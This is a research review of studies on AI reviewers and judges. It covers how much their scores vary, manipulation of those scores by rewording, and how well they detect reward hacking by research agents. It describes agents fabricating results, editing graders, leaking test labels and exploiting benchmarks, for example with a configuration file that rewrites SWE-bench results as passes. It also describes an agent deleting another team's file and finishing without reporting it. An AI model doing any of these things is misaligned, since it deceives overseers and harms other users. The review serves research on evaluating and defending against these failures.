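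Access to evidence also helps models check individual numbers. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether numbers in papers by research agents could be traced to the underlying results. It certified 97% of the traceable numbers in the held-out set, but 11 of the 102 numbers it certified were not traceable.

### Whether judgement before an experiment predicts its result

In a 2025 study of the "ideation-execution gap", Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either human experts or a language model. Reviewers who read only the ideas had rated the model's as more novel. After the researchers ran the experiments and wrote them up, scores for the model's ideas fell further than scores for the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. So human reviewers also could not tell from the text which ideas would work out better.

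An appealing text can mislead automated judges in the same way. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared research ideas that people had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the final text preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. These choices are not necessarily mistakes, because the untested versions might have worked, but the judge could not see the experimental evidence that had shaped the ideas people carried out.

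Some benchmarks use human preferences in place of results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and the paper estimates that another human would match them on 77%. The comparison favours people because the researchers discussed their scores and revised them, while the models had no such discussion. An exchange in the paper's online discussion confirms that agreement among the researchers was better than chance only after this step. Neither percentage shows which proposals would have succeeded.

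*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results, and divided each research task between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment and interprets its outcome. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. The Researcher receives a score on validation data after each experiment, but its final score comes only from separate test data.

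The eight tasks include selecting training data and pretraining a language model, and each allows 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is how much less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same score:

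compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

Because two attempts rarely end at the same score, the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost. It declined one of the eight tasks, which barely affected the result.

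Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, and this growth has not accelerated. Recent progress has therefore mostly helped models reach good results sooner, and has improved their best results much less.

*TasteVal* is evidence that models can plan a series of experiments well when they learn from each one, but not that they can predict from a proposal alone whether an idea will work. A poor first experiment uses some GPU time, but its result helps the Researcher choose the next one. A judge that wrongly rejects a proposal doesn't find out about the mistake, because nobody runs the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models the research problem and chose tasks with quick, easily measured results.

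### Why the studies disagree

The results range from 21% to 99% partly because the studies used models from different periods. The 21.1% recall on real errors in SPOT comes from o3, a 2025 model, while the 99% comes from Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. In roughly the same period as o3, the best models found about 30% of the errors planted in policy papers. The fields differ, but this 30% is a much fairer comparison for o3's score than the 99% is. It suggests that real errors were somewhat harder to find than planted ones, but not nearly five times as hard. Because o3 is an older model, its score is weak evidence of how well current models find real errors.

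The studies also set different tasks:

| Study | Flaws | What the model can see | How the items were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebadian and colleagues | One, planted | A plan and its sound copy | Easy pairs removed |
| Ho and colleagues | Any number, real | A plan without results | Clear cases on which reviewers agreed |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | One or more, planted | A finished paper | Error types from a codebook |
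| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | One or more, real | A finished paper | Errors that led to a correction or retraction |
| Iversen and colleagues | Any number, real | A paper and its code | A random sample of papers |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | None planted | The result of each experiment | Tasks with quick, measurable results |

Much of the apparent gap between *Tampered ML* and *SoundnessBench* comes from whether the model sees one plan or two at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6% in *Tampered ML* when it rated each plan alone. In *SoundnessBench*, it accepted 96.1% of sound proposals and rejected 26.0% of unsound ones, for an average of 61%. Chance is 50% for both measures. The *Tampered ML* score is based on ranking, so unlike the *SoundnessBench* average, it does not depend on the model's threshold for approval. Both results still show a modest ability to judge a plan without comparing it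 to another.

When a paper has several errors, a verifier may report some and miss the rest, which lowers recall, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found. The verifier also has more chances to find at least one error, which may be enough if the goal is only to decide whether a person should read the paper. A test with a single planted flaw measures neither effect.

Access to code or data also matters, because some errors can't be detected from a paper's text. The high precision of Iversen and colleagues' agent therefore doesn't show that the same model would do well if it read only the papers.

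The choice of items can make a test harder or easier than ordinary reviewing. Removing easy pairs made *Tampered ML* harder. Ho and colleagues left borderline papers out of *SoundnessBench*, which made it easier, but the models tested still approved most of the unsound proposals. SPOT contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it cannot measure whether models find errors that everyone has missed. None of these collections consists of work written to mislead an automated judge, and such work could raise the false acceptance rate further.

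## Experiments on changing a reviewer's verdict without changing the research

An author may find it easier to reword a paper until an automated reviewer approves it than to improve the research. To measure how well this works, researchers keep the science in a paper fixed, change something else, such as the abstract, and compare the reviewer's scores before and after. In some studies, a model instead writes papers about experiments that nobody ran. A reliable reviewer would give the reworded paper the same score as the original and reject the invented one.

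Scores also vary when the paper stays the same, because language models generate text partly at random. A change in score can be attributed to a change in wording only if it is larger than this variation.

### How much a score varies by itself

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a test of this variation that Zongrui Yang and a team at the University of Auckland published in October 2026. Each model reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for only 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the percentage was in the low thirties.

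Requiring ten identical scores is a strict standard, because one different score is enough to fail. If a model gives each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently in each review, the chance that all ten scores match is 0.945^10, or about 57%. GPT-6-Sol may therefore have deviated in only about one review in 18. It could also be less consistent: if its scores never changed on 56.5% of the papers and split evenly between two values on the rest, it would give the usual score about 78% of the time.

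Most deviations were small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Voss treats even a change from 6 to 7 as a basic failure, which seems too harsh for a ten-point scale. A change from 5 to 6 matters more, because 5 is just below the acceptance threshold on ICLR's 2025 scale and 6 is just above it.

How consistent a model appears also depends on how many times it grades each submission. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two models each graded 52 research submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same grade all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. If Astra is equally likely to deviate from its usual grade on every submission, grading each one ten times would lower its percentage to about 70%.

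The standard deviation of a model's repeated ratings of the same paper is easier to compare across studies. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured it by having each model review each of ten papers ten times. It was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A one-point rise between two single reviews by Gemini 3.5 Flash would therefore be weak evidence of a real effect.

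Replacing the model can change scores much more than repeating the review. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers. The models' average scores ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, and the share of papers they rated at least a weak accept ranged from 7% to 99%. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Verdicts on the same papers can also shift between versions of one model, so *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) recommends recording the version and validating the acceptance threshold before using a model.

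### Rewording a paper

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems, and changed only the abstracts. The abstract is about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. For each paper, a program generated different abstracts, had an AI reviewer (Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4 Mini) score the paper with each one, and kept the most successful. One version of the method preserved the original abstract's meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third exaggerated the paper's claims.

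A rewording succeeded if the average score from eight reviews rose by a statistically significant amount (at the 5% level). With the best of the three methods for each paper, the success rate was about 38%. Successful rewordings raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 and GPT-5.4 Mini's by 0.88. Rewording an abstract took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

Chance explains some of these successes. If the three attempts were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false success for 14% of papers. The true rate is probably lower because all three attempts are compared with the same original reviews. The reported gains also leave out the papers on which the method failed. If those papers' scores did not change, the average gain across all papers was only about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

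Scores were easiest to raise for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, with a success rate above 50%, compared with less than 30% for borderline papers. One rewording of an abstract, meant to preserve its meaning, raised the paper's score from 3 (rejection) to 6 (borderline acceptance).

The reviewers also raised their scores for soundness, which measure whether the methods are valid and whether the evidence supports the claims. Soundness and contribution scores rose more than presentation scores. A clearer abstract might justify a higher presentation score, but it cannot make an experiment more valid.

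Abstracts developed against one model also raised scores from others, including the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an author doesn't need to know which model will review the paper. The abstracts succeeded less often on the other models, but when they did, scores rose about as much as on the original model.

The evidence for journal papers is weaker. On 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, writing a new abstract succeeded for four (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) with GPT-5.4 Mini. One success in 20 is what a test at the 5% level would produce by chance. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads.

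Changing more of the text may have a larger effect. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) revised how the abstract, stated contributions and surrounding narrative were presented, without changing the scientific content. Scores rose by at least one point in 75.1% of cases, averaged across models, and the mean gain was 1.21 points out of 10. The 75.1% isn't directly comparable with the 38%, because the study that reported 38% defined success by a statistical test instead of a fixed gain.

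*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* examined which aspects of wording affect AI reviews, using 4,200 rewritten papers and more than 42,000 reviews. How a paper framed its evidence and presented its novelty had the strongest effects. Technical vocabulary and complex sentences mattered much less.

*PaperAnchor* (2026) includes the reverse experiment, which puts wrong numbers into about 60 papers and leaves the rest of the text alone. A good reviewer should give the altered papers lower scores. One wrong number lowered the average score from Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by 0.17 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Five wrong numbers lowered it by 2.63 points. Two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 4.76 points on average, so nobody could recognise the effect of the five errors from a single review's score.

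### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built an agent based on GPT-5 that writes machine learning papers without running any experiments. It invented data, plotted them and wrote a complete paper around them. To make the papers convincing, it used five strategies, such as exaggerating gains and choosing favourable comparisons, both separately and together. It had no information about the reviewers and did not revise papers in response to their scores.

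Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues set the acceptance threshold with the help of 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They used two versions of the threshold:

- The first made the models accept the same share of real submissions as the conference had.
- The second was the lowest score above which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the conference.

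With the most successful combination of strategy and threshold, the reviewers accepted 82% of fabricated papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) stresses that this rate comes from a simulated review, not a real conference. Even so, approval by these reviewers was nearly worthless as evidence against fabrication. If they had accepted every genuine paper, their approval would still have multiplied the odds that a paper was genuine by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

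The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity in their comments but still gave it a passing score. Ebadian and colleagues found a similar problem with flawed experimental plans, where models identified a flaw but gave it too little weight. Someone who uses only the score misses the written concerns, which are the most useful part of such a review.

The three reviewers are 2025 models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026. Another study gives some evidence about newer models, because its AI-written papers also contained invented results.

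### Whether automated reviewers prefer machine-written papers

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 ICLR submissions by people with papers on the same topics written by a research agent that used DeepSeek models. Running every experiment would have cost too much, so the agent predicted its results. To keep the comparison fair, no predicted gain could exceed the gain in the matching human paper. The revised study used GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, as the reviewer. On a separate test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected human papers, GPT-5.5's scores correctly predicted 80% of the conference's decisions.

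GPT-5.5 scored the machine-written papers significantly higher than the human-written ones, but human reviewers showed no preference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results to GPT-5.5. The researchers did not ask the models to look for fabrication, so the experiment is a milder test than *BadScientist*. It still suggests that newer reviewer models can also give high scores to results that no experiment produced.

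It is harder to tell why the models preferred these papers, because the two groups differed in their ideas and results as well as their language. In a test that came closer to holding the research fixed, human papers received higher scores after a language model had polished them. But GPT-5.5 still gave low scores to human papers on subjects such as risk and fairness after several revisions, although human readers considered these papers valuable.

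Real conferences provide much more data but less experimental control. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Initially, reviewers who used AI appeared to favour papers written with AI assistance. This pattern could arise without any preference for machine-written text if weaker papers are more often AI-assisted and AI-assisted reviewers are more lenient towards all weak papers.

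### Verdicts that depend on irrelevant context

A verdict can also change when the text under review stays the same. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge 1,520 chatbot replies. The models classified most of these replies as either safe or unsafe. In some conditions, one extra sentence in the instructions described a consequence of the scores, such as that low scores would cause the developer to retrain or shut down the chatbot, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

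The judges usually became more lenient. In 58 of 72 comparisons, leniency increased or the verdicts did not change. The largest shift came when good scores would lead to the chatbot's release, which is a reason to be stricter. The share of subtly harmful replies that a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Because this 9.8-point drop is the most extreme result, it probably overstates the usual effect.

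A search of this model's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences, so a judge's explanation may not reveal what influenced its verdict. The study used older models and did not cover research papers, so the size of the effect on a paper's score is unknown. Still, the result is a reason not to tell a research judge what will happen to an agent whose claim it rejects. The paired comparisons of experimental plans showed that the order in which the plans are presented, though irrelevant, can also affect the verdict.

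### Defences and their measured effects

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to make reviewers look for fabrication. They either added a fabrication check to an ordinary review or asked only whether the paper was fabricated. With both methods, reviewers did barely better than chance at telling fabricated papers from real ones.

Averaging repeated reviews reduces noise but does not remove a consistent bias. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) measured how well a model's verdicts matched the true decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the acceptance threshold at 6 out of 10, agreement stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 however many reviews were averaged, because the scores were too generous. Moving the threshold so that the model rejected the right share of papers raised agreement to 0.288 with a single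 review. *BadScientist* also calibrated its thresholds, but most papers by its most successful method still passed.

Adding reviewers to a panel reduces its random errors, as Jiang and colleagues proved for independent reviewers, but it does not correct the errors its members share, which Kohli found to be common. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels on 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and together they missed 33–47% of the weaknesses people had raised. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

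Some authors have hidden text in their papers that tells an AI reviewer to be favourable. Wang, Liu and Xu (2026) warn in *When AI reviews science* that such text can produce unjustifiably positive reviews. Inspecting the document can often reveal the text, and ICLR treats hiding it as misconduct. Inspection does not help against reworded abstracts, which look like ordinary editing.

**Giving the reviewer more evidence.** The largest measured improvement came from giving reviewers the records of the research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on detecting hidden flaws in the methods of AI research systems. Half of the cases were flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the paper and 81.5% with files from the research process as well. Improving an abstract does not change the numbers in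 a run log, but an agent that controls its own log could falsify those too.

### Human reviewers also disagree

*FARS* (2026) reports that when people reviewed 95 papers by an automated research system, all of a paper's reviewers gave the same rating in only 28.4% of cases. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-6-Sol's 56.5%, because it compares different people, while the Auckland team compared one model with itself. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly by having each score the same material from 50 papers twice. The model's judgements were more consistent than people's, but the paper cautions that a consistent model may simply be repeating the same bias.

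*FARS* also describes a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, in which two independent human committees judged the same papers and disagreed on 23% of decisions to accept or reject. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions. If each committee accepts 25%, the other rejects nearly half of those papers (11.5% of all submissions). In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models were more consistent than human ones.

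Things other than the research can also sway human reviewers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list biases related to an author's characteristics, the topic and the method among the known faults of human review. In their experiments, AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. That result concerns the quality of reviews of ordinary articles. It does not conflict with the rewording experiments, because a reviewer can write excellent comments and still be easy to manipulate.

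The main disadvantage of automated reviewers is that their mistakes are more alike. Mueller found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. An author can also test hundreds of versions of a paper on a model before submitting it, which is hardly possible with human reviewers. Rewordings that succeed with one model often work on others too, so an author who finds one can influence several models on a review panel.

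Having people make the final decision offers some protection, but they may rely on an inflated AI review. The evidence from conferences is mixed. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance at ICLR 2024. In a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, allowing reviewers to use language models had almost no effect on scores or decisions (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). The ICML result is stronger evidence about the effect of allowing AI help because assignment was random, but the experiment did not test papers written to exploit that help.

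## Experiments on detecting reward hacking in research runs

Rewording an abstract can raise the score a judge gives a paper, but a research agent scored by an automated metric check needs a better number, which it can get by reward hacking. The check often cannot detect this because it computes the score from whatever files the agent leaves at the end of the run.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to make a language model answer requests faster. The agent's program returned dummy tokens during the speed test, and the measured speed rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. A real improvement could have produced the same figure, so someone has to read the code or the run log to tell the two apart. Computing the score on held-out data doesn't remove the problem, since an agent can often read the scoring code and fit its work to the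 metric.

### Eight kinds of hack

Li and colleagues at Meta sorted the hacks they found in research runs into eight kinds. The first six can occur in almost any task, and the last two depend on how a particular task measures success.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | The agent writes fake result files that report a perfect score on a search task. |
| Grader hijack | It edits the scoring script to keep the best random seed instead of the average. |
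| Label leakage | It adds the held-out test set to the training data, with up to ten copies of each example. |
| Omission | It reports the best saved version of a model when the task requires the final one. |
| Synthetic substitution | It swaps the required evaluation model for a smaller one and adds a rewritten metric. |
| Skipping the work | It repackages saved predictions from earlier methods as a new method. |
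| Overfitting | It knows that the test set has equal numbers of each class and forces its predictions to match. |
| Measurement exploit | It returns dummy tokens while the script measures speed. |

Trying many ideas, starting from a pretrained model and using less compute are all legitimate if the agent still does the task. Whether a practice counts as reward hacking depends on the task's rules. For example, many researchers routinely keep the best saved version of a model, which is a hack only when the task asks for the final version. A judge therefore needs to know the task's rules as well as what is in the log.

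### Tasks with an optional shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut that they are free to ignore. Its three machine learning tasks use synthetic tables of numbers. An agent receives training data and a public test set, edits a prediction program and scores it on the public set as often as it likes. The researchers then score the program on a hidden test set that lacks the shortcut.

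In the first task, each row of the table comes from a source, such as a user or a device, and the same sources appear in the training and public test sets. The number to predict is

target = part predictable from the features + offset of the source + noise

The features account for about 40% of the variance, the source offset for another 40%, and the remaining part for about 20%. A program that uses only the features can therefore explain at most 40%. A program that also averages the four training targets from the same source can estimate the offset and explain about 75%, but this doesn't work for new sources in the hidden test set, which have no training targets to average.

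In the second task, the training data contains four near-copies of every public test row, each with the same target as that row, so a program can copy the answer. The labels in the third task are random coin flips, so a program can consistently beat 50% only by fitting the public labels, as in the attack on contest leaderboards that Blum and Hardt described.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven models in about 180 runs each: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two language model judges read the code, the log and both scores for each run. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the task without a pattern.

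Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The judges had instructions to count any submission whose score came from a shortcut, even if the agent found the shortcut through ordinary optimization. On the second task, a standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would exploit the copies automatically. In half of the runs, agents also had no rule about validity and were told only to get the best score without using the test labels. The 57.1% is therefore a good measure of how often the public score was misleading, but a weaker measure of how often agents knowingly cheated.

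In 59.3% of the 681 runs that both judges agreed were hacked, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid in its own writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacked runs.

In the other half of the runs, agents received a validity rule that gains from leakage, duplicates or shared sources did not count, and that they should discard such experiments and report the problem. The hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, though chance could explain the increase.

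Prasad and colleagues then asked four of the agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure. This made no visible difference. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 55.6% without the labels and 56.3% with them, although the samples were small.

The validity rule did affect what the agents wrote. On tasks that an agent hacked both with and without the rule, it openly questioned the method's validity in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. The rule may therefore help readers of the final report, even when the agent submits the same flawed program.

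On the first two tasks, every run labelled as a hack had a larger error on the hidden test set, by a median of 1.005, compared with 0.012 for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference does not independently confirm the labels. People also labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases, and each judge agreed with them on 19 of the 25 cases with clear labels.

### Finding the hack in a run log

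Usually nobody has planted a shortcut in the task, so a judge has to find the reward hacking in the run log. Li and colleagues published HackBench in October 2026 to measure how well language models do this. They had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, work on 13 long machine learning tasks through a command line.

Real hacks were hard to collect for HackBench because, in preliminary experiments, the agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few kinds, such as fabrication and picking favourable seeds. In BaitBench, by contrast, the validity rule had only a small effect. The results may differ because BaitBench puts an easy shortcut in every table. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, was also the model that responded most to the rule. HackBench doesn't report how often the agents hacked in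 the preliminary experiments, so its observation is weak evidence that a prohibition is enough.

The final set has 169 run logs, 41 with natural hacks and 128 with inserted ones. To find natural hacks, the team screened logs with GPT-5.6 Sol, then had people check the results. GLM-5.2 made the other logs by inserting hacking commands into real logs and changing the later outputs that those commands would have affected. For example, if an inserted command overwrites a score, a later command that prints the score must show the new value. Two other models audited every altered log, and people settled the models' disagreements.

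The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. A judge reads the log with its commands numbered and returns the numbers of the hacking commands. Its result for each log is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If command 140 is the only hack, a judge that flags commands 140 and 141 has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. A judge that flags only command 141 has an F1 of zero.

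Claude Opus 5 was best at detecting the hacks, with an average F1 of 64.88 out of 100. Muse Wonder, a Meta model, scored 61.47, and the other six models scored below 53. GPT-5.6 Sol found many hacks (68.55% recall) but also flagged many commands that were not hacks (54.84% precision). GLM-5.2 scored lowest, at 32.33, although it had inserted most of the hacks itself.

Opus 5's F1 is lower than both its average precision (69.68%) and its average recall (72.64%). This can happen because HackBench calculates F1 for each log before averaging. For example, a judge might name one of ten hacking commands and no other commands in one log, then name the only hacking command along with nine innocent ones in another. Its precision and recall would each average 55% over the two logs, but its F1 would be 18% in both.

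### Noticing a hack and naming the command

HackBench measures only whether the judge identifies the right commands, so Opus 5's score of 64.88 is not the share of hacked runs it would catch. A judge that identifies command 141 instead of 140 scores zero, even though it has detected a problem and a person who looked at that part of the log would probably find the hack.

Opus 5 must have named a real hacking command in at least 72.64% of the logs, because its recall averaged 72.64% across logs and cannot exceed 100% in any one of them. For deciding which runs a person should inspect, this share is more relevant than F1.

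HackBench contains no clean runs, so it cannot measure how often the judge raises false alarms on them. If hacked runs are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms would make most of the judge's alarms wrong, just as most of the accepted proposals in the example with 1,000 proposals were not genuine. The precision figures don't measure this rate either, because every log they come from contained at least one hack.

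Inserted hacks also leave out the agent's reaction. After a real hack, an agent may build on the false score, explain it or try to hide it, but in an altered log the agent's later commands stay as they were. An inserted hack could be easier to find than a real one because it fits poorly with the rest of the log, or harder because no earlier reasoning leads up to it.

The set of natural hacks has a different bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates and any hacks it overlooked are missing. None of the logs come from an agent trained to evade the judge being tested.

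Another way to get reliable labels is to plant opportunities for reward hacking that a program can monitor. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built such opportunities into command-line and coding tasks, so no judge is needed to tell whether an agent used one. Researchers can also use this design to test whether a warning prevents hacks that it doesn't describe. However, the program can count only the planted hacks, and an agent may find others.

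### Flaws in the benchmarks themselves

Many hacks work only because the scoring system has a weakness. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to look for these weaknesses before anyone runs a benchmark. The agent first maps how the scoring works, then searches for eight classes of flaw, such as answers stored where the tested agent can reach them, or a scoring program that shares its environment with the tested agent. Finally, it writes an exploit that raises the score without solving the tasks.

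The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point. It may use only information and actions available to a model under test.

An agent can cheat on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software benchmark used by the Darwin Gödel Machine, by adding a nine-line configuration file. The scoring program runs its tests in a container that already includes the agent's changes, and it restores the known test files but leaves new files in place. The testing software then loads the configuration file automatically, and the file rewrites every test result as a pass.

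Wang and colleagues also cite the real case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the projects' version histories.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. One of the nine was MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning engineering tasks, whose main flaws were accessible answers and gaps in the scoring logic. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The total number of flaws is a poor measure of severity because one flaw that affects every task is enough to compromise a whole benchmark.

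A second coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits failed almost everywhere, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On the others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, most tasks remained hackable. Wang and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs a new design if the agent and the scoring program run in the same process.

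The four benchmarks with better designs improved with further repairs. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were hackable. BenchJack found no working exploit on WebArena and OSWorld, which test the use of websites and desktop computers. Claude Code powered both the attacker and the defender, so a different attacker might still find one.

These results show what an agent can do when told to find exploits, but they don't measure how often agents find exploits during ordinary work. They also show that testing a repair requires searching for new exploits as well as rerunning the known one.

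### Combining a judge with a score

The HackBench paper includes another experiment, AutoBenchmark, in which a score and a judge revealed different problems. A research agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to create a benchmark for other research agents and improve it over ten rounds. In each round, two models attempted the benchmark's ten tasks. The aim was a hard benchmark, so lower scores were better, but the agent could also lower them by making the tasks impossible. A language model judge therefore checked each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and gave an overall verdict.

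In one version, the judge found that the supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes that revealed the answers. The solvers' scores were close to perfect, but they would also have been if the questions were too easy, and the two problems need different repairs. The judge could not have distinguished them from the score alone. In another version, the agent cited a textbook chapter, but the file it had saved was the home page of a university's public health school, an error that could occur whatever the score was.

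The judge's verdicts also affected which version the agent built on. In a run on judging authors' replies to reviewers, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the judge rejected it as infeasible. The agent went back to building on the third version, and its eighth version scored 43.5 and passed every check. In a run without human guidance, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, so only the judge's verdicts distinguished them.

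Without scores, a judge would have missed other problems. The version selected from the unguided run passed all five checks, but Claude Opus 5 scored 98 on it, so it was too easy to be useful for measuring strong models. Scores from models outside the loop also showed whether a benchmark was hard in general or only for the two solvers. Nemotron, an NVIDIA model that gave the agent no feedback, scored 39.1 on the best benchmark about replies to reviewers when people had given detailed guidance, and 81 when they had given one sentence.

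These cases are good evidence that the two checks can complement each other, but they do not show how large the benefit is. All the settings included the judge, and Muse Spark 1.1 served as creator, solver and judge, so errors common to all three roles could have gone unnoticed.

A second check may also add little. In *EvilGenie*, a test of hacking on programming problems, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The hacks included hardcoded answers and edits to the test files, which a judge can see. On BaitBench's task without a pattern, by contrast, the evidence for all 41 hacks that both judges identified came from the course of the run and was not directly visible in the submitted code.

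### Whether newer models hack less

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a December article on the news site TechRadar, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

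OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1%. Two Google models released in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

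The Gemini 4 models hacked less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is consistent with newer models hacking less, although these models may differ in more than age. The large differences between companies' models also suggest that a recent release date does not guarantee less hacking.

Gray Swan tested ordinary tasks rather than research runs, and its definition of cheating is broad. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. A model that avoids deleting files in use might still exploit near-copies in a data table.

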